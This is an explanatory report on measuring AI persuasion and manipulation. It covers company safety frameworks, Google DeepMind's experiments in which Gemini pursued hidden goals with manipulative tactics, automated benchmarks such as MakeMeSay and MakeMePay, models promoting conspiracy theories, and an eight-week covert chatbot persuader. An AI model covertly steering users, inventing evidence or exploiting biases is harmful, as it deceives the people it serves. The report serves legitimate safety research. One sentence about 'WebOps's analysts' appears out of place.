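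### Why OpenAI tracked persuasion and then stopped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first plan for catastrophic risks, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act on their own. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep, and the concern was that an equally persuasive model could supply such conversations at almost no cost.

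OpenAI set four levels for how persuasive a model is. A "low" model persuades about as well as a poor article, and a "medium" one about as well as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model matches a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place.

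In early 2025, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from its models as medium. The ChangeMyView test probably could not have produced a higher rating. Even if the evaluators had preferred the model's reply every time, that would have shown only that the model wrote better than Reddit users, not that it could swing a national election. OpenAI itself had called the risk thresholds speculative.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many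 of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. The 2023 framework had included persuasion even though it defined catastrophe in much the same terms and harm to an election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The company had therefore changed its judgement about persuasion more than its definition of harm.

OpenAI did not put persuasion on its new list of subjects for further research either. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. A high persuasion score no longer blocks a release under the framework.

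### Google's threshold and the European rules

Five months later, by contrast, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers for which it sets a critical capability level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. That wording doesn't specify how many people must change, or by how much.

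Google also sets an alert threshold intended to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. Google examines flagged models more closely. It can release even a model at the critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, still called the manipulation level "exploratory" in March 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, keeps that level and adds lower levels for significant but less than severe risks, none of which covers manipulation.

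In Europe, companies that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. Signatories must do this even if their own frameworks leave persuasion out. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that both the Code and the Act define manipulation mainly by its results. This complicates testing, because researchers can't do significant harm to volunteers to see whether a model is capable of it.

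### Google DeepMind's experiments with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) and how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity).

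Each participant did one of three tasks. In the policy task, people said how much they supported a national policy, and could later sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra $1 on their strategy. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

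About a third of the people in each task talked to a Gemini model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a Gemini model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The rest were the control group and turned over flip cards with short arguments that favoured one side.

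The study reports odds ratios, and the table gives the percentages behind them. "Strengthened" is the percentage of people who moved at least halfway from their first score to the end of the scale, among those who began neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for. "Flipped" is the percentage who crossed the midpoint, among those who began on the other side.

| Task and outcome | Flip cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
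|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
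| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and finance, Gemini clearly changed more beliefs than the cards did. Behaviour changed less, as it had with the Army's films. Petition signatures rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, but chance could explain the rise in donations. Finance was the only task in which more people risked money, and even that result is hard to interpret because participants staked the dollar on whatever strategy they had chosen. The measure therefore seems to include people who ignored Gemini's advice and backed their own plan, perhaps only because the conversation had made them more confident.

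The cards also contained arguments, so the gaps are probably smaller than they would have been if the comparison group had read nothing. But reading six short cards takes less time and attention than a conversation, and the study doesn't show how much of the gaps came from Gemini's skill and how much from the extra attention.

Differences between the cards also affect the conclusion that Gemini was most effective in finance. The finance cards strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs, compared with 47 percent for the policy cards and 58 percent for the health cards. After talking to Gemini, people were less likely to strengthen their view in finance than in policy. Gemini was still most effective in finance at changing the minds of people who began on the other side.

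### More tactics, similar results

The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the policy task, an AI judge found at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a goal and no such instructions.

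On policy topics, one version of Gemini gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other, but their effects on beliefs were almost the same. The two versions strengthened 56 and 55 percent of beliefs and flipped 49 and 46 percent, and chance could account for both differences. Instructing Gemini to manipulate helped it strengthen beliefs about finance, and helped it both strengthen and flip beliefs about health, but the researchers did not count manipulative tactics in the finance or health conversations.

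Results also varied by tactic. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting, which would explain both the tactic and its failure.

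The AI judge is another weak point. It was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed even less with ordinary raters, at slightly below chance. WebOps's analysts also had trouble deciding what counted as a softened militant. The large gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is therefore more reliable than either number alone.

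### Health and India

In the health task, Gemini did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs when it had only a goal. Participants also found it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than people did in the other tasks. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution about medical subjects made it stick to its instructions and talk less freely. They also note that the health cards were written as reviews from other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but a company that tested only health would have been much less worried than one that tested only finance.

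Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US results did not differ significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, for example by donating or paying for a trial, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

This is good evidence that results from one country don't carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that Indians respond differently to AI, because the researchers pooled the conditions within each country. If Indian participants donate more often regardless of what they read, the pooled figures will differ even if Gemini has the same effect everywhere. Comparing the gap between Gemini and the cards in each country would test whether Gemini's effect differs.

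### Nine automated methods

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, and developers release models every few weeks. Many evaluators therefore use automated tests, in which software or another AI model replaces people. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues asked whether such tests agree with one another. They adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the target of persuasion in every method that needed one.

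They compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column of the table compares each method's order with the models' order on two general tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and the other of following instructions.

| Method | What the tested model has to do | Correlation with general capability |
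|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a secret codeword out of the persuadee | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | 0.50 |
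| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a falsehood | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Left out as unreliable |

The rankings from the eight reliable methods had a mean correlation of only 0.25. Across all nine methods, seven different models came first, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because each of the eight ranked the models much the same on each half of its items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the mean correlation only to 0.29. Most methods put the smallest models near the bottom, but among the five most advanced models the mean correlation was zero. Five models is a small sample, but these are the models that matter most to regulators and for safety frameworks.

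General capability explained part of the limited agreement between the persuasion tests. When the researchers controlled for it, mean agreement fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Subjective Opinion tracked general capability more closely than any other persuasion test, so a developer could learn most of what its ranking shows from an ordinary capability test.

### When a model refuses

Refusals account for more of the disagreement. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and, like GPT-OSS-120B, nearly every game of MakeMePay. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Leaving refusals out raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

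To see the problem, suppose someone asks two models to write 100 messages each, claiming falsely that the flood-barrier tax will double everyone's rent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 70 | 0 |
| Tries and succeeds | 27 | 45 |
| Tries and fails | 3 | 55 |
| Score with refusals as zero | 27% | 45% |
| Score with refusals left out | 90% | 45% |

Model B looks more dangerous on the first score and model A on the second. The first score describes what a user gets from the product as sold, and the second is closer to what someone could get after finding a way around A's refusals. Neither score measures ability alone. Model A may have agreed only to the mildest or easiest requests, in which case 90 percent would be too high for the rest.

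Much the same happened with False Claim. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across all the models. Counting only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood raised the method's average agreement with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38. A model that is highly capable of manipulation can therefore get a low manipulation score because it has good safeguards.

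*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measures willingness to persuade separately from skill, by counting how often a model agrees to try. On clearly harmful topics, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried 35 percent of the time. A test that scored refusals as zero would probably have ranked Gemini 3 Pro well above GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of how persuasive it was.

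Developers can measure a model's abilities more directly than outsiders can. For the dangers it still tracks, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. Academics usually have to test the released product, so Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that academics use several tasks and report refusals separately, including indirect ones.

### What a simulated persuadee can stand in for

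With a simulated persuadee, researchers can test every model on the same listener, which isn't possible with groups of people. They can run the test thousands of times, and they can study fraud or incitement without exposing anyone to it. Simulation also helps them study the persuading model's behavior. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, they again found that Gemini used many more manipulative tactics when instructed to. But the rates were more than twice as high as with real people, at 64.5 percent with the instructions and 22.3 percent without. Gemini evidently behaves differently depending on who answers, so even its own behavior is hard to measure exactly without people.

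A simulation is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would be persuaded. GPT-4.1-mini loses nothing when it "donates" $50 in MakeMePay, whereas a person might need the money for rent or have a friend who warns them. Language models may also agree too readily. In 2024, Anthropic tried to replace its human raters with models, but the models' scores did not match people's well. One reason it suspected was that the models agreed with whatever argument they had just read.

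Models' rankings can also depend on the simulated listener. When Dementaviciute and colleagues switched to a Claude model as the persuadee in two of the methods, the new rankings correlated reasonably closely with the old ones, at 0.77 and 0.83. But Reduce Meat used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and their rankings correlated at −0.30, meaning that models that did better with the easy one tended to do worse with the hard one.

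Simulated persuadees, like Simulmatics's simulated voters, need to be tested on messages whose effects on real people are known, including some that failed to persuade. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, only some automated methods have been compared with people at all. Agreement with people was strong for methods that score how persuasive an argument is, and mixed for methods that try to measure a change in belief or behaviour.

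## Large experiments on AI persuasion by the UK government and universities

Universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have run the largest tests of AI persuasion on people. In a typical test, people type back and forth with a model about a political issue for about ten minutes, and their opinions move by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale.

These experiments are better designed than most of the historical cases. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive model or a control group, whereas SCL's method was to compare the same group before and after a campaign. In the latest UK experiments, the control group also chats with a model, but about a neutral subject. This *active control* removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot from the comparison. The experiments have thousands of participants, whereas Project Revere tested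 each ratio of leaflets in only one town. The researchers preregistered most of the experiments, so readers can check whether they changed their questions after seeing the results. They have also published disappointing results, as Hovland's section did with the Army's films.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with tens of thousands of UK adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues. People could leave after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

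Conversation worked better than a single message. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written, a gain of 41 percent. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. The researchers then measured what else made a difference:

| Change | Extra effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
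| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training, the team taught a second model to predict from earlier conversations which replies would change minds, then used it to choose among several possible replies at each turn. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Another method, training models to imitate the most successful conversations, produced no detectable gain.

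The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come mainly from the training OpenAI added later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that such training will matter more than size in the near future. That is fair when comparing today's largest models with slightly larger ones. But the models they tested differed in computing power by a factor of more than 10,000, and at 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, the largest would be over 6 points more persuasive than the smallest.

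The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026 the institute and its university partners compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. The policy experiments covered ten issues, which the debaters had picked as the ones they could argue best. The researchers instructed the models to rely on information.

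| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
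| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were paid for about eight hours of preparation, received a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI, and had a chance to win a £1,000 prize. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

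The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds to do it, while the models had written 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the estimated difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

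So the models delivered far more words than coached debaters but did not make better use of each one. The typed format made this a bigger advantage than it might be elsewhere. People could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A debater speaking at 150 words a minute would say about 240 words in 95 seconds, which is close to the length of the AI's messages. The experiments did not test speech, which the team leaves to future research.

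In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. This is a much clearer effect on behaviour than Google DeepMind found with Gemini, where chance could explain the rise in donations. One likely reason is that the team told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, which had worked in earlier research on behaviour. However, the bonus was tiny, and people had only just received it.

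### Why earlier studies found a tie

A year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI ahead by 0.02 SD, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the town with the flood-barrier vote, where the SD is 25 points, that would be half a point. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older and broader review of 121 experiments, which also found AI and human communicators about equal at changing attitudes and behaviour.

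Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message, which removes most of AI's advantage in speed and length, as the limits on the models did in the contest with debaters. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of zero combined comparisons that AI won with others that it lost. Conversation seemed to favour AI when the researchers analysed several factors together, but they warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis.

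Speed and length probably don't explain the whole change. The slowed-down models still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as the random laypeople had in the first experiment. Better models and better instructions must have contributed too.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a much larger sample and found a clear advantage for conversation with both models they checked, so their result deserves more weight.

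### Voters and campaign advertisements

The UK experiments were about policies, on which many people have only weak opinions. Views about presidential candidates should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), with experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Conversations of three to five rounds changed people's candidate preferences in all three countries, and by more than video advertisements usually do.

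Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. That knowledge could have made them more guarded or created a demand effect. The study also measured preferences and intentions, not votes, and its comparison with advertising was indirect because the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other people.

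In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with campaign-style videos on two American issues. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants. Talking to a model raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their previous study. After adjusting for differences between the samples, they put the video's effect at 5.9 points and the models' at 13.6.

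These are percentages of people who changed their answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the UK results. The immigration video also lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The video may have been more persuasive per minute. A campaign would also have to get people to start the conversation.

Claude models were the most persuasive in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Grok was generally the least. In the second experiment, which pooled both issues, the effects ranged from 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 11.8 for Grok 4.

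### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues explain most of their results by *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Instructions to use facts were more persuasive than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more facts. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Overall, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects between conditions.

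The contest with human experts fits this account. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the team slowed them down. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. When the models were slowed down, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

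But neither team varied the number of claims by itself. Instructions to use facts may also change a model's tone, and slowing the models down changed the length and speed of their replies along with the number of facts. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the slowed-down models should also have beaten the coached debaters. The models made 12 claims per conversation and the debaters made only about five, judging by the increase the researchers report, yet they tied.

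Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instructions to use facts, and on average the instructions made no difference. They cut GPT-5's effect on opinions from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, but seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive. An AI judge then rated the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had no clear link.

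The causation in that last finding may run the other way, since a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree. The ratings also measured how prominently a model used evidence, not how many claims it made, so they don't directly contradict the UK results. Information probably explains much of AI's advantage over people who type slowly, but it is less useful for predicting which model or instruction will persuade best.

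### Persuasion and accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were rated accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were rated accurate. A conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims when the model was told to use facts, compared with about two otherwise.

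The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

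Accuracy can also depend on which side a model argues for. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two December papers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion could spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

Political positions are rarely just true or false, so these experiments can't show whether the truth has an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. A model then argued either for or against it. In all but the third row of this table, the models had permission to invent evidence:

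| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were roughly as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard version followed the instructions 97 percent of the time. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

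Costello and colleagues had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. Random assignment still makes the total gap between the two groups reliable, but how much of it came from promoting the theory and how much from debunking it is less certain. If just thinking about a theory for ten minutes made people believe it 3 points more, the first row would mean that the model's arguments added 10.6 points when it promoted the theory and removed 15.1 when it debunked it. The model would then have been more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

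Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effectiveness at promoting the theories by almost two-thirds, but it still debunked them about as well as before. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. In the rest it still persuaded people, mostly with statements that were true but misleading. For example, a model could mention that the mayor of the flood-barrier town once worked for the construction company, but not that this was 30 years ago. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, but it repeated an earlier one with only the instructions changed.

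This result shows that the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy depends on which side the model argues. Being accurate made the model much less persuasive when it defended something false, but little or no less persuasive when it argued against the falsehood. A rule that models must be truthful would therefore handicap some persuaders much more than others, although they could still choose their facts selectively.

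Corrections worked too. After a model had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers who had arranged the deception corrected it immediately, and people misled by a chatbot elsewhere may never get a correction.

Participants were also more careful about what they would post online than about what they believed. Debunking cut the proportion who said they would publicly share a post supporting their theory by 24 percentage points. The three models that promoted theories as instructed raised it by only 4 to 9 points, and chance could explain each of those increases. The posts were hypothetical for ethical reasons, so the results show only what people said they would do.

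### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The team had not preregistered the follow-up.

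An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is evidence that some of the original change was real. Someone who had moved a slider only to please the researchers would have little reason to do so again ten months later. If the true figure is near the middle of the estimated range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, the effect is also large for a single conversation, given that the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off.

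Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list other limits. Their participants had signed up for paid online surveys, and people who would never do so may react differently. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas much real persuasion happens between friends, or between patients and doctors they trust. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part and might have done better than debaters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the most important limit may be attention, because people may be least willing to sit through the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best without being paid.

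## Why measured effects shrink outside the study

The UK experiments on AI moved opinions by roughly 10 points, while field experiments on ordinary election campaigning have mostly found effects close to zero. Part of that gap may be real, since a conversation with a good model may persuade people more than a leaflet does. The rest has four likely causes: journals prefer studies that find an effect, people outside a study can ignore the message, researchers often measure something other than what a campaign wants, and rival messages and time weaken the effect.

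All four problems affect the older persuasion literature. The large, preregistered AI experiments mostly avoid the publication problem. Their main weaknesses are that participants are paid to listen and that most measure only opinions.

### How honest studies add up to an exaggeration

Suppose the leaflet for the flood-barrier tax raises support by 1 point. A researcher gives it to 310 residents and compares them with 310 others. If the SD is 25 points, her *standard error*, the typical distance between her estimate and the true effect, is 25 × √(2/310), or about 2 points. A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so she can report a success only if her estimate is above 3.9 points, almost four times the true effect.

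If 1,000 researchers ran the same test, about 72 would find a significant rise, and those 72 estimates would average 4.8 points. About seven researchers would find a significant fall. If journals published only the 72 significant rises, readers would see dozens of independent studies agreeing that the leaflet works and would overestimate its effect almost fivefold, even without any cheating. Larger samples remove most of this exaggeration. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.35 points, about four in five studies find a significant rise, and the estimates from those studies average 1.1 points.

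Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured the problem for nudges in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, that try to alter behaviour without forbidding anything. Their data included every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that design nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

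DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the difference, or roughly 5 points, to selective publication, which the small samples of the academic trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges' subjects and methods. The 70 percent figure is less certain than the two averages because it depends on a statistical model of unseen studies. The government effect was small but useful, since 1.4 points is 14,000 people in every million.

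Selection has also shaped persuasion research. The Army's sleeper effect, for example, rested on a subset of the questions. Selection explains much less of the recent AI results. Chen and colleagues had 19,145 participants, enough for effects of 10 or 20 points to reach significance without luck. Selection still inflates results, to a lesser degree, when a team tests many versions of a message and reports the effect of the best one, because chance usually contributed to that version's score.

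### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The most direct evidence on exposure comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026), a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

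Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, less than a tenth of the 0.36 SD from the single open conversation. In the flood-barrier town, those effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The study assigned participants at random, and one open conversation changed many minds about the policy. Stubborn participants, or a policy on which nobody changes their mind, therefore can't explain why the covert chatbot failed. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations.

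Covert persuasion may have had such a small average effect because few users raised the policy, or because the chatbot's arguments barely moved them. Suppose only a tenth of users ever raised the policy, and the arguments moved those people by 0.34 SD. The average across the whole group would be 0.034 SD, the reported figure. The average would be the same if everyone had raised the policy often but moved by only 0.034 SD. The difference matters to a company that wants to persuade its users, because it could fix a lack of opportunity by having the chatbot raise the subject itself.

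The groups also differed in more than exposure. The open conversation had an obvious purpose, so a demand effect may have inflated its 0.36 SD effect. Some of the covert arguments were probably weeks old by the end of the study. The covert estimate could also be off by chance, by nearly 0.09 SD either way if the three groups were equal in size, before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, or as high as about 0.12 SD, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

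### What a low reply rate does to a campaign

A campaign can argue openly, unlike the covert chatbot, but few people reply. Before the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS for one campaign's results. Only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a vendor reported a higher reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, and said that 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts. The vendor's 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts.

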